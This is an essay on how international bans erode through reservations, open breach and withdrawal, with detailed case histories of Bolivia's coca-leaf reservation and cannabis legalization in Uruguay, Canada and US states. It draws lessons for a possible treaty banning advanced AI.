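# How international bans erode: reservations, legalization and withdrawal, and what they suggest about a ban on advanced AI

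## What a prohibition regime is and how states get out of one

Governments have agreed by treaty to ban some activities worldwide, including the slave trade, the non-medical use of narcotic drugs and commercial whaling. Some of these bans have since weakened. Bolivia left the main drug treaty and rejoined with an exception for the coca leaf, Uruguay and Canada legalized cannabis while remaining in the treaty, and Japan left the International Whaling Commission. What weakens a ban once economic interests and public opinion turn against it?

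The question now also applies to AI, because researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties to stop anyone from building the most capable systems. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a proposal to cap the computing power that a developer may use to train an AI. Other proposals would ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at almost all mental work. No such treaty is in force, so estimating how long one would last requires looking first at bans that states have already tried, and then asking whether a ban on advanced AI would erode in the same way.

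### Prohibition regimes

The term "prohibition regime" comes from the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann. His *Global prohibition regimes* (1990) studied norms that forbid an activity in both international law and domestic criminal law, and that apply to private persons as well as governments. A prohibition regime is the set of international rules behind such a norm, under which states ban the activity and punish those who carry it out. Nadelmann's examples include piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. A treaty that only limited how many missiles a government may own would not qualify, because it would not apply to private persons. Nadelmann finds two main reasons why states build these regimes. No state can suppress a cross-border crime alone or with one neighbour's help, and people also want the activity stopped for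 moral and emotional reasons, including humanitarian feeling, religious belief, fear and prejudice. Whether a regime works depends on commitment, resources and how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement.

Nadelmann's article, as quoted in reading notes posted online as *Nadelman* (2008), describes how prohibition regimes grow. At first, most societies accept the activity and states often take part in it. Jurists, religious groups and other "moral entrepreneurs" then recast it as an evil, and campaigners press for criminal laws and conventions. If they succeed, police act against the activity in much of the world and international bodies coordinate the work. In some cases a fifth stage follows, in which the activity survives only on a small scale and in obscure places. None of the stages describes a regime's decline, but two of the quoted remarks are relevant to it. Nadelmann observes that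 these norms typically mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated global society, which suggests that a ban is especially vulnerable when a dominant state changes its own law. He also writes that technology can change how well policing works against a given crime over time.

### The drug treaty and the whaling treaty

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs opened for signature on 30 March 1961 and consolidated half a century of earlier drug treaties. Article 4, its central rule, requires parties to limit the production, manufacture, trade, use and possession of the listed drugs exclusively to medical and scientific purposes. The drugs fall into four schedules with different levels of control. Schedule I includes opium, coca, cannabis and derivatives such as morphine and heroin. Parties must also make it a crime to grow, make, possess or sell the drugs outside the permitted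 purposes. The law professor Neil Boister explains in an introductory note for the United Nations (Boister, in *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs*) that this duty is subject to each state's constitution, and that negotiators needed this proviso because legal systems differ so much.

Nearly every state has joined the drug ban. The status list for the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961, as Amended by the Protocol* (1975) gives 186 parties. Two bodies oversee them. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of governments, sets policy and decides which drug belongs in which schedule, after advice from the World Health Organization. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of thirteen independent experts, checks the estimates and statistics that states submit each year. The ban's sanctions are rather weak. The INCB can demand explanations, declare publicly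 that a party has violated its obligations, and recommend that other states stop trading drugs with that party, but it cannot order them to stop. Earlier drafts contained a mandatory embargo and a power to make local inquiries, and Boister records that the 1961 conference dropped both because states guarded their sovereignty.

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling did not start out as a ban. Fifteen governments signed it in Washington on 2 December 1946 (govinfo, *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, 1946), and it entered into force in November 1948. Japan joined in April 1951.

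The preamble to the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) describes the over-fishing of one species after another, but it also anticipates larger catches once stocks recover. The rules on seasons and catch limits are in an attached Schedule, which the International Whaling Commission can change by a three-quarters vote, with one vote for each member government. In 1982 the Commission used this power to declare a moratorium on commercial whaling from 1985, meaning a ban that it intended to review and might lift. The Commission has no police, so each government punishes the whalers under its own jurisdiction. Because the preamble anticipates larger catches, whaling states could appeal to the treaty's original purpose against the moratorium, an argument that advocates of legal cannabis lacked.

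### The routes out

A state that no longer wants to obey a ban can try to amend the rule for everyone. Under Article 47 of the Single Convention, a proposed amendment passes if no party objects. If one does, the UN's Economic and Social Council may call a conference. Bolivia proposed an amendment on coca chewing in 2009, and it failed when other parties objected.

A reservation is a narrower step, in which a state formally declares when it joins a treaty that one of the rules will not bind it. For example, Article 49 of the Single Convention let a joining state reserve the right to permit coca-leaf chewing for a 25-year transitional period, which has since expired.

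In the drug treaties, an objection is one state's protest against another's reservation or amendment. In the whaling convention, it is a government's refusal to accept a new rule in the Schedule, and the rule does not bind that government until it withdraws the objection. Norway objected to the moratorium and has hunted whales commercially under that objection.

States can also use an exemption that the drafters wrote for another purpose. The whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, and Japan hunted under such permits for three decades.

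Open breach means staying in a treaty while openly permitting what it bans, as Uruguay and Canada did with cannabis. Such governments seldom accept the word "breach", but Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice (2018) report in *The Evolution and Modernisation of Treaty Regimes* that the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) regards regulated markets for recreational cannabis as plainly outside the treaties.

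Withdrawal, which the drug treaties call denunciation, is a lawful exit after notice. Japan left the whaling convention this way in 2019. Finally, a state can withdraw and then rejoin (re-accede) with a reservation, as Bolivia did after its proposed amendment failed.

These routes are partly substitutes for one another, so a treaty that blocks one may push states towards another. Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice make a similar argument by comparing drug control with environmental treaties, whose parties hold regular conferences that can update the rules. They conclude that outdated treaty machinery helps to explain why drug control has adapted so little and why states have turned to creative legal argument. The whaling case complicates this, because a procedure for change is of little use to a state that cannot win the votes. The Commission meets regularly and can rewrite its Schedule by vote,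 yet Japan left anyway.

### The default rules on reservations and withdrawal

When a treaty is silent on these matters, states turn to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was adopted in 1969 and entered into force in 1980. Article 4 limits the convention to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, so it does not directly govern the 1946 and 1961 conventions, though many of its rules also bind states as customary international law. It would apply directly to a new AI treaty, at least between states that are parties to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

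Article 19, in the British government's edition (Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980)), allows a state to make a reservation when it signs, ratifies or otherwise joins a treaty, with three exceptions:

- the treaty prohibits the reservation;
- the treaty permits only specified reservations, and this is not one of them;
- the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

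The article gives no right to add a reservation years after joining. Nor can a state normally withdraw from a single clause, since under Article 44 a right of withdrawal covers the whole treaty unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, otherwise. A state that wants a late exception and cannot win an amendment therefore has to leave the treaty and rejoin with a reservation, as Bolivia did.

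Article 54 lets a state withdraw from a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Article 56 covers treaties that have no exit clause. A state may not leave such a treaty unless the parties evidently intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must then give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators could therefore, in principle, choose not to include an exit clause.

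Even then, Article 62 offers a narrow way out. A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do under the treaty. Finke suggests this might happen under an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. The argument would be weak if the negotiators had discussed that danger, as they surely would have.

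Article 60 may matter more. It lets any other party suspend its own obligations when one party commits a material breach, if the treaty is of a kind in which such a breach radically changes every party's position. Cannabis shops in Canada hardly change the position of other countries, but a secret training run by one great power might radically change it, so a single breach could unravel an AI ban much faster than a drug ban.

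### Text, compliance and belief

Erosion is a lasting loss of a ban's legal reach, of compliance with it, or of the belief that it is right. International relations scholars make similar distinctions. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), they judge a norm's robustness by its legal character and institutions, by compliance and implementation, and by concordance, which is roughly how far states endorse the norm in what they say. Researchers often combine these measures, but a norm can be strong on one and weak on another.

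The drug treaties show how far practice can drift from the legal text. A World Bank working paper counted 180 parties to the Single Convention in 2005 and claimed that every national government accepted the core principle of drug control. Membership has not shrunk since, and Article 4 still limits cannabis to medicine and science, yet several governments now license what the article forbids. Bolivia's reservation instead narrowed the ban's legal reach. This brought a previously unlawful practice back within the rules, so compliance on paper improved.

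Compliance can also be poor while a ban's text and governments' belief in it stay the same. *Regulating Global Security* calls a prohibition regime "weak" when much of the world has criminal laws and coordinating institutions to enforce it, but deviant states, weak states and criminal organisations keep the activity going. Such smuggling is a failure of enforcement and need not mean that any government has changed its mind. Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice, borrowing a distinction from the political scientists Paul Diehl, Charlotte Ku and Daniel Zamora, separate a regime's "operating system", its treaties and procedures, from its "normative system", the values and goals behind them. They find that the procedures for cannabis lag behind the changed views of some members. Belief is harder to observe than text or compliance, because a government may praise a rule out of habit or to please an ally.

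Different kinds of evidence bear on each. Case histories can establish the order of events and the reasons officials gave, but a handful of well-known cases cannot show how common erosion is. Comparative studies of many norms can test whether a pattern recurs, provided they don't cover only norms in trouble. Counts of treaty withdrawals give a base rate for lawful exits but miss open breaches entirely. Polls and market figures can show whether opinion and money shifted before the law changed. They must have shifted first to have driven the change, but that order falls well short of proving that they did. Formal models show when a state would benefit from breaking a ban, given assumed gains and losses, but those gains and losses are disputed for advanced AI.

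## Case history: Bolivia's reservation on the coca leaf

Coca leaf typically contains between 0.2% and 0.8% cocaine. People in the Andes have chewed it for thousands of years, and *The World Health Organization coca review* (Jelsma, 2026) compares its mild stimulant effect with that of coffee. Martin Jelsma works at the Transnational Institute (TNI), an Amsterdam group that campaigns for drug law reform. The Single Convention placed the leaf in Schedule I alongside cocaine and required its parties to end coca chewing. Bolivia spent four years trying to end that obligation for itself, and finally did so by leaving the treaty and rejoining.

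### The duty to abolish coca chewing

Article 49 allowed 25 years for ending coca chewing. This period began when the treaty entered into force in December 1964 and expired on 12 December 1989, as Jelsma (2011) notes in *Lifting the ban on coca chewing*, citing the official commentary.

The evidence behind the rule was poor. A UN commission of enquiry briefly visited Peru and Bolivia and recommended suppression in 1950. Before the work began, its head, Howard Fonda, told an interviewer in Lima that chewing caused "racial degeneration" and that the commission's studies would confirm this. In 1952 an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that chewing was so close to addiction that governments should treat it as addiction, according to druglawreform.info's *Coca leaf and the UN Drugs Conventions*.

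Peru and Argentina made reservations on coca chewing when they signed the convention, but both later gave them up. Bolivia joined in 1976 without one. It was then under a military dictatorship that ignored indigenous people's rights, as the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA) pointed out when it defended Bolivia's later conduct. Bolivia still kept a legal coca market, which put it in open breach of the convention for decades. In its report for 1994, the INCB acknowledged that the convention conflicted with the laws of coca-chewing countries and called for a solution, but none came.

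In January 2009, more than 61% of Bolivian voters approved a new constitution. Its Article 384 protects coca as part of the country's heritage and declares that the leaf in its natural state is not a narcotic. The constitution also gave the government four years to denounce, and if need be renegotiate, any treaty that contradicted it, according to Youngers in *Bolivia Officially Returns as a Party to the 1961 Single Convention*. The government therefore had a deadline to resolve the mismatch between Bolivia's treatment of coca and its treaty obligations, which earlier governments had tolerated.

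### The amendment that eighteen states blocked

Bolivia first tried to change the rule for everyone. In March 2009 it proposed a small amendment, deleting the two sub-paragraphs of Article 49 that deal with chewing coca leaf. Bolivia's ambassador Pablo Solón explained at the United Nations' *Press Conference by Bolivia on Amendment to Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2011) that coca leaf would stay in Schedule I and no country would have to lift its own ban on chewing.

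By the deadline of 31 January 2011, eighteen states had objected. Jelsma lists them as the United States, the United Kingdom, Sweden, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Russia, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Estonia, France, Italy, Bulgaria, Latvia, Malaysia, Mexico and Ukraine. Solón put the number at seventeen in the United Nations' *Press Conference on Bolivia's Proposed Amendment to 1961 Narcotic Drugs Convention* (2011), but the dated list in *Objections and support for Bolivia's coca amendment* also has eighteen. Egypt, Macedonia and Colombia had also objected but then withdrew their objections.

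A single objection was enough to stop the amendment from passing automatically, but the Economic and Social Council could still have called a conference, which would in principle have decided by simple majority. Most of the objectors wanted to avoid a conference, though Germany did not. Jelsma attributes their reluctance partly to cost but mainly to fear that other states would propose amendments of their own.

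Almost no objector defended the ban on chewing itself. The United States replied that the convention limits narcotic drugs to medical and scientific purposes and that coca leaf is on its list. Six other governments largely copied the US text, while Sweden, France, Italy and Estonia worried about a precedent or a "negative signal". Jelsma points out that the United States and Britain had themselves pressed for amendments in the early 1970s. He argues that the objectors were in effect asking Bolivia to keep violating the convention instead of changing it. He is a campaigner, but his reading fits the record fairly well, since several objectors professed respect for coca chewing while insisting on a text that required its abolition.

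### Leaving in order to rejoin

Bolivia's legislature then passed Law 147, approving a withdrawal and instructing the government to apply to rejoin with a reservation. The government deposited the withdrawal on 29 June 2011, and it took effect on 1 January 2012, according to the United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Communication* (2012). The UN Secretary-General received Bolivia's application on 29 December 2011, three days before the withdrawal took effect, and circulated it on 10 January 2012. The other parties then had twelve months to object. Bolivia rejoined on 11 January 2013, the day after that period ended, and the convention came back into force for it on 10 February, according to the United Nations' *Bolivia (Plurinational State of): Accession* (2013).

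Bolivia was outside the treaty for a little over thirteen months. According to *A Regretful Spirit*, a commentary from the time, it could have returned within about 30 days. But it had made its return conditional on acceptance of the reservation, so the UN's treaty office waited. President Evo Morales promised in his letter to the Secretary-General that Bolivia would keep obeying the rest of the convention.

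The reservation applies only within Bolivia. There the government may allow:

- traditional coca chewing;
- other uses of the natural leaf for cultural and medicinal purposes, such as coca tea;
- growing, trading and possessing as much leaf as those uses require.

The reservation does not cover cocaine, and exporting the leaf remains illegal. Bolivia also promised to keep controlling the crop so that it is not used to make cocaine.

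The reservation was a better result for Bolivia than the amendment would have been, because the amendment dealt only with chewing. The INCB had observed in 1994 that even coca tea was illegal under the conventions, although their drafters had not intended that. The result was worse for Peru and Argentina, because the amendment would have lifted the duty to abolish chewing from every party, whereas the reservation exempts only Bolivia.

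### How fifteen objections fell short

Article 50(3) governs reservations that the convention does not already allow. A state that wants to join with such a reservation notifies the Secretary-General, and the reservation is permitted unless a third of the parties object within twelve months. If fewer object, they cannot stop the state from joining on those terms, but they need not accept any obligation towards it that the reservation affects.

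Sources disagree slightly on how many objections Bolivia's opponents needed. UNODC (2013), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, counts 183 parties, and a third of 183 is exactly 61. WOLA counts 184, and since a third of that is 61.3, it arrives at 62. The likeliest explanation is that Bolivia itself was the 184th. Jelsma also counted 184 parties in March 2011, when Bolivia was still one of them, but it was outside the treaty while the period for objections ran. UNODC's figure is therefore probably the right one. (Solón had predicted a threshold of 63, which matches neither count.)

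The difference did not matter, because only fifteen states objected, about 8% of the parties and a quarter of the number required. They were Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Portugal, Russia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ten of them, including every member of the G8 group of large industrial powers, had also opposed the amendment. WOLA reports that the United States had arranged for the G8 to object together.

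Two coalitions of similar size, led by the same great powers, thus got opposite results. The amendment drew 18 objections, far more than were needed to halt it, and the reservation drew 15, far too few to stop it. Bolivia had found a procedure in which the great powers' opposition counted for less, without winning any extra support from them between 2011 and 2013.

### The dispute over the manoeuvre

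A week after the withdrawal, the INCB conceded in *International Narcotics Control Board Regrets Bolivia's Denunciation of the Single Convention* (2011) that the step might be "in line with the letter of the Convention" but called it contrary to the spirit. The board warned that the integrity of the whole drug control system would be undermined if governments could leave and rejoin to shed particular duties. In the annual report for 2011, its president, Hamid Ghodse, warned that the achievements of a hundred years of drug control would be at risk if other states used the same mechanism (quoted by WOLA).

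Several governments made a legal version of this argument in their objections, which the United Nations published. Sweden held that a state should never withdraw solely to return with a reservation, and called this a misuse of the procedure. It was also the only objector to defend the aim of ending traditional drug use. Ireland argued that leaving and rejoining in this way compromised the rule against adding reservations after joining, and it doubted Bolivia's commitment to the purpose of the convention. Italy considered the move a breach of good faith. Finland thought Article 50(3) could not be used for this purpose, and declared that the convention would apply between Finland and Bolivia without the reservation.

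Britain objected for a different reason. It feared that the reservation would lead to more coca and more diversion into the cocaine trade, though it acknowledged coca's cultural importance in Bolivia and welcomed recent cuts in the crop. Mexico cited the integrity of the convention and its own criminal law, which makes producing coca leaf an offence. Mexico withdrew its objection in November 2018, after reviewing how international discussions on drugs had developed.

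Most of Bolivia's defenders were groups that already wanted the treaties to change. In *Bolivia's legal reconciliation with the UN Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (2011), the International Drug Policy Consortium called the withdrawal the most proportionate way to reconcile the drug treaties with Bolivia's duty to protect indigenous culture. Barrett (2011) argued in *International legal commitments* that Bolivia would breach several other treaties if it carried out the Single Convention as written. WOLA granted that the procedure is rare and controversial in international law, but held that it is generally acceptable when a state has no other way to resolve a legal conflict. Bolivia had tried to amend the treaty, and many of the same countries had stopped it.

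The texts of the objections do not support WOLA's further claim that most of them were about procedure and had little to do with coca. Of the fourteen objections other than the Dutch one, five (those of Sweden, Ireland, Italy, Finland and Portugal) complain about Bolivia leaving and rejoining, and seven, including Sweden's, express the fear that coca or cocaine production would grow or become harder to control.

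The defenders seem to have the better legal case, at least for the Single Convention. Article 50(3) gives the other parties a year to reject a reservation, and Bolivia agreed to stay out of the treaty if they did, so it did not force its terms on anyone. Sweden's worry is harder to dismiss as a general matter, because the rule against late reservations has little force if a state can avoid it by leaving the treaty for a year. How much that matters depends on how many states would do so.

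### Whether the warnings came true

No other state has so far followed Bolivia in leaving the convention and rejoining with a reservation. The UN's list of reservations to the amended convention, as it stood in November 2025, has only two new entries from other parties after Bolivia's. One is an American statement refusing to recognise Palestine's membership, and the other is a Vietnamese reservation on the settlement of disputes. In June 2011 the TNI/WOLA Drug Law Reform Project's *Bolivia Withdraws from the UN Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* advised Peru, Colombia and Argentina to follow Bolivia's example, but none of them did. Russia had feared that states would use the precedent to bring in more liberal drug laws, but the states that later legalized cannabis did not follow Bolivia either.

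The main reason other states haven't copied Bolivia may be that they had little need to, rather than that the ban is strong. Peru, Argentina and Colombia all permit some coca use under domestic law and have tolerated the conflict with the treaty. Bolivia's constitution required the government to act, and its president led the coca growers' movement. To get its reservation, Bolivia had to spend a year outside the convention and quarrel publicly with the G8, and a government that can ignore the rule with few consequences has no reason to do the same.

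The prediction about supply is harder to test. Solón put Bolivia's coca crop at 30,400 hectares in January 2011. The UN's figure for 2023 was 31,000 hectares, about 2% more, according to AP's *Bolivia retoma la erradicación de hoja de coca*. These two figures don't show what happened in between, but they give no sign of a lasting increase during the reservation's first ten years. The crop then grew rapidly, to 34,000 hectares in 2024 and 36,400 in 2025, against a legal limit of 22,000, according to UN figures in Independent en Español's *Aumenta un 7% los cultivos de coca en Bolivia en 2025* (2026). ABC News' *A brew of ancient coca is Bolivia's buzzy new beer* reports American estimates that the crop doubled between 2006 and 2021, but that period began seven years before the reservation.

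Other causes explain the recent growth better. The legal leaf trade has not grown as fast as the crop, and *Record Coca Crops in Bolivia Feed a Growing Global Cocaine Demand* (Vicent Fernández, 2026) attributes the expansion to world demand for cocaine. Domestic politics probably contributed. In 2025 the crop grew by 22% in the Chapare, where supporters of Morales dominate, and shrank by 4% in the Yungas, the other main growing area. A feud between Morales and his successor Luis Arce had halted eradication in the Chapare for almost a year.

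The reservation also seems unlikely to have caused a boom. It changed Bolivia's standing under the treaty, but Bolivian farmers had been selling to a legal domestic market long before. A proper test would compare Bolivia with Peru and Colombia, which grow coca without a reservation, and would need many years of data on both coca and cocaine. Bolivia has no official figures for cocaine output. Infobae's *Bolivia presenta en la ONU su política antidrogas basada en cinco ejes* (2026) reports a recent estimate by the country's anti-drug chief of around 300 tonnes a year, but a single estimate cannot show a trend.

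### The World Health Organization review

In June 2023 Bolivia again tried to change the rule for everyone, asking WHO to review whether coca leaf belongs in Schedule I. Colombia endorsed the request a year later. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence can recommend keeping a substance in its current schedule, moving it to another or removing it from the schedules. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides on proposed changes to the Single Convention's schedules by simple majority, so here too a few objectors could not have blocked Bolivia by themselves.

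Outside academics spent a year reviewing the scientific literature for WHO. They found no evidence that the leaf causes clinically meaningful harm to public health, and no significant potential for dependence. WHO then chose a committee of fourteen medical experts to draw the conclusions, none of whom came from the Andes or specialised in coca. The committee met in October 2025, and in December WHO announced that it would recommend no change. A WHO official told delegates that month that no committee member had dissented, according to CND Blog's *Side event interactive dialogue on the WHO ECDD recommendations* (2025).

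WHO (2026) accepts that chewing coca and drinking coca tea do not appear to pose significant risks to public health. It favors keeping the leaf in Schedule I because the cocaine market is expanding quickly, farmers are planting more coca, and the leaf is easy and profitable to turn into cocaine. The committee feared that looser controls could pose an especially serious risk to public health. WHO adds that countries can still protect traditional uses in their own laws. Because WHO had proposed no change, the Commission had nothing to vote on when it met from 9 to 13 March 2026.

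The fullest reply is *Coca Chronicles*, by Jelsma and John Walsh, who directed WOLA's drug policy programme when Bolivia rejoined. They criticize the committee's use of "convertibility", a rule that extends the convention to substances easily converted into a controlled drug. In their reading, the rule is meant for precursors, chemicals whose molecules change during conversion, as when thebaine becomes morphine. Cocaine is already present in the leaf, and a solvent merely extracts it. They note that the committee had never used this argument when reviewing other psychoactive plants, such as khat and kratom. WHO answered that, in the spirit of the convention, it does not matter which process turns a harmless substance into a dangerous one.

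Their other main point is that the convention regulates coca growing and cocaine production in separate articles, which would stay in force if the leaf were removed from the schedules. They also doubt that anyone would extract cocaine from legal coca products. They estimate that a kilogram of cocaine would take about 700,000 tea bags, which would cost almost $90,000 in Colombian shops, while a kilogram sells wholesale in Europe for around $20,000.

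That calculation answers the concern about tea bags but not the one about diversion from farms, where cocaine producers now get their leaf. Bolivia already has 14,400 hectares of coca above its legal limit, and a legal export market might make unlicensed fields harder to distinguish from licensed ones. Jelsma and Walsh instead expect a regulated market to separate the legal and illegal trades more clearly. Neither side has much evidence. But the Bolivian surplus grew while the leaf was in Schedule I, which supports the critics' suspicion that the classification does little to restrain cocaine.

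Politics may also have played a part. The United States, France and Peru had all spoken against removing the leaf from the schedules before the committee reached its conclusion, and Jelsma and Walsh believe this influenced the committee. They also describe how Bolivia's earlier success in securing a reservation worked against it. The European Union defended the outcome partly by arguing that national exemptions and treaty reservations already allow traditional uses, although several of its members had objected to Bolivia's reservation. A reservation can therefore reduce pressure to change a ban even as it narrows the ban's reach.

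Bolivia's new president, Rodrigo Paz, took office in November 2025 and has moved closer to the United States. His interior minister, Marco Antonio Oviedo, spoke to the Commission in March 2026 about monitoring the coca crop, better interdiction and international cooperation. Infobae's report of the speech mentions no call to reclassify the leaf. The government has resumed eradication and supports the return of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which Bolivia expelled in 2008. Its new plan for 2026 to 2030, described in Infobae's *El Gobierno de Bolivia lanzó una nueva política antidroga* (2026), is to gradually reduce the crop to the legal limit while treating leaf for traditional and legal uses separately.

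The plan still relies on the legal market that the reservation protects. Paz can keep the reservation without campaigning for it because it has no expiry date, unlike the temporary reservations that Article 49 allowed in 1961.

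## Case history: legal cannabis in Uruguay, Canada and the US states

Bolivia left the Single Convention for a year to obtain a lawful exception for the coca leaf. The governments that legalized cannabis, by far the world's most widely used illicit drug, never obtained an exception. They stayed in the treaty and let people openly sell what it forbids. Their experience shows what consequences a state faces for an open breach, and it gives some evidence on whether one breach weakens a ban for everyone else.

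### What the treaty requires for cannabis

Licensed cannabis shops conflict with Article 4(c), which limits the listed drugs to medical and scientific purposes. The article makes no exception for a party's constitution.

Article 36 of the *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961) does make an exception for constitutional limits, but only to the duty to treat drug offences as crimes and to punish serious ones adequately, particularly with prison. A country can therefore stop punishing cannabis users if its courts rule that the penalties are unconstitutional. Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in October 2018 that the ban on non-medical cannabis use was unconstitutional, according to the UN Information Service. The exception would hardly excuse a government that licensed shops, because Article 4(c) would still apply.

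The treaty leaves more room elsewhere. Article 22 requires a party to ban cannabis growing only if that party considers a ban the best way to protect public health and keep the crop out of illicit trade. *Balancing Treaty Stability and Change* (Jelsma, Boister and colleagues, 2018) explains that governments may also decriminalize possession for personal use and supply medical cannabis under certain controls. But it agrees with the INCB that the treaty prohibits regulated sale for non-medical use. Two of its five authors work for TNI and WOLA, which campaign for reform, so their agreement with the board is somewhat more persuasive.

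### Uruguay's law and its human-rights defence

President José Mujica proposed a national cannabis market in June 2012, and Uruguay's parliament passed the law in December 2013. Elected politicians led the reform, and public support was tepid at first. Adults who register can buy cannabis from government-licensed producers, grow it at home or join a club that grows it collectively. Sales began in July 2017. Jelsma and colleagues report that by early 2018 more than 21,500 people had registered to buy cannabis and more than 8,100 to grow it, and nearly 80 clubs had licences. Officials estimated that about a fifth of the country's cannabis users had registered.

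Uruguay's defence starts from the preamble to the Single Convention, which gives the health and welfare of humankind as the treaty's goal. Officials argued that prohibition had failed to achieve this and that a regulated market would do better. They also argued that health and security are matters of human rights, and that a state must put human rights first when its human-rights and drug-control duties conflict. Uruguay also promoted the general point through UN resolutions on human rights, sponsoring one at the Commission on Narcotic Drugs in 2008 and co-sponsoring another at the Human Rights Council in 2015.

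Uruguay's claim that human rights duties take priority over drug control duties has some support. In 2014 the UN General Assembly resolved that governments must carry out drug control with full respect for human rights, and the UN's special rapporteur on the right to health had taken a similar position in 2010. Uruguay's claim that the two sets of duties conflict is weaker. The drug treaties allow governments to spare cannabis users from punishment, and Uruguay could have done so without licensing anyone to sell to them. The duties would conflict only if human rights law required a legal market, and no human rights treaty contains such a requirement. Bolivia had a better argument, because the duty to abolish coca chewing directly targeted an indigenous custom. Jelsma and colleagues are sympathetic to Uruguay, but they too conclude that appealing to human rights does not by itself resolve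 the conflict between the treaties.

The INCB told Uruguay that its law violated the convention, as it told the United States and later Canada. Uruguay changed nothing in response. The law outlasted Mujica's presidency, and by 2018 Jelsma and colleagues saw little risk that a later government would reverse it.

Foreign banking law put more direct pressure on Uruguay's market than the INCB did. In 2017 banks threatened to close the accounts of pharmacies that sold cannabis, because they feared breaking American money-laundering rules. Those rules applied because cannabis was still illegal under US federal law, even though several American states had legal shops by then.

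### Canada's Cannabis Act

Justin Trudeau's government introduced its cannabis bill in April 2017, and the Cannabis Act took effect on 17 October 2018. Canada became the second country to fully legalize recreational cannabis, letting adults buy it from federally licensed producers, according to UN News' *Canada’s legalization of cannabis ‘contravenes’ international convention* (2018). It was the first G7 member to do so.

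Canada neither withdrew from the Single Convention nor entered a reservation, though it had time to try. If it had given notice in June 2017, two months after introducing the bill, and followed Bolivia's timetable, it would have left the convention more than nine months before legal sales began. A member of parliament from the opposition New Democratic Party similarly complained in CBC's *International Narcotics Control Board remains troubled by Canada's pot legalization plan* (2018) that the government had had plenty of time to deal with the treaties and had not acted.

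The lawful route would have been awkward, though. Canada had objected to both Bolivia's amendment and its reservation, so it would have been asking other governments for the kind of exception it had twice opposed. An exception for cannabis, the world's most popular illicit drug, might also have drawn far more than the fifteen objections Bolivia faced. The INCB held that legalization was inconsistent with the 1988 drug trafficking convention as well, so Canada would have needed to settle its position under at least two treaties.

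The board warned Canada repeatedly. In its report for 2016, it called the limit to medical and scientific use a principle "to which no exception is possible", and it repeated the warning in its next report. In April 2018 an official of its secretariat sent a brief to the Canadian Senate's foreign affairs committee, which was studying the bill. On the day the law took effect, the board accused Canada of "weakening the international legal drug control framework" and undermining the rules-based international order, as quoted in Radio Canada International's *UN drug watchdog slams Canada’s cannabis legalization* (2018). It also planned to examine the matter at its session that November, according to DW's *UN drug agency slams Canada for legalizing pot* (2018).

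Russia also criticized Canada. Its ambassador in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, accused Canada of violating several UN treaties and called its plans "all the more defiant" because Canada was then a member of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, according to Daily Hive's *Russia accuses Canada of violating international law with cannabis legalization*. The accusation was presumably unwelcome to a government that often defends the rules-based order, but it carried no material penalty.

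The board never recommended that other countries stop trading drugs with Canada, its strongest measure. A halt in trade would have threatened hospital supplies of morphine and other controlled medicines while barely affecting the cannabis that Canadians grow and sell at home. The board did invoke a formal power, Article 14 bis, in its report for 2018, but it did so to call for more international help with Afghanistan's drug problems. The treaty's measures are better suited to governments that need assistance or depend on imports than to a rich country that has decided to break the rule.

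### The US states and the federal government

Voters in Colorado and Washington State approved ballot initiatives to legalize recreational cannabis in November 2012. Federal law still banned the drug, and federal agents could have arrested growers and shopkeepers in both states. But under the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Constitution, Congress cannot order a state to pass a criminal law or make state police enforce a federal one. Both states were therefore free to repeal their own bans, and the federal government would have needed to use its own agents in place of local police to enforce prohibition there.

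The Obama administration chose not to attempt this. In August 2013 the Justice Department issued guidance to federal prosecutors, known as the Cole memo after Deputy Attorney General James Cole. Under it, prosecutors would generally leave state-licensed businesses alone if the state regulated them strictly and respected federal priorities such as keeping cannabis away from minors and out of other states.

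To reconcile this with the treaty, American officials argued, among other things, that the United States still complied because cannabis remained a crime under federal law. That argument is incomplete. The Constitution prevented the federal government from giving orders to Colorado, but the federal government chose not to prosecute licensed businesses. Under the rule in Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a country also cannot normally use its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. Article 36 of the Single Convention does allow for constitutional limits, but only on penalties, and nothing in the US Constitution stopped federal prosecutors from seeking those.

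The INCB also rejected the argument, insisting that the ban applies in full to countries with federal governments. In a later annual report, quoted in an article that Decibel Gardens reposted, the board acknowledged that "a special issue may arise" when a federal government has no power to compel its states. According to the article, the board still considered the United States out of compliance.

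The other American argument, made by the State Department from 2014, was that governments should interpret the drug conventions flexibly and tolerate each other's different policies. Jelsma and colleagues consider this legally flimsy and think its likely purpose was to prevent the state laws from starting an open debate about treaty reform. If that was the aim, it succeeded at the UN General Assembly's special session on drugs in April 2016, where governments avoided the subject and adopted a document declaring that the conventions already "allow for sufficient flexibility".

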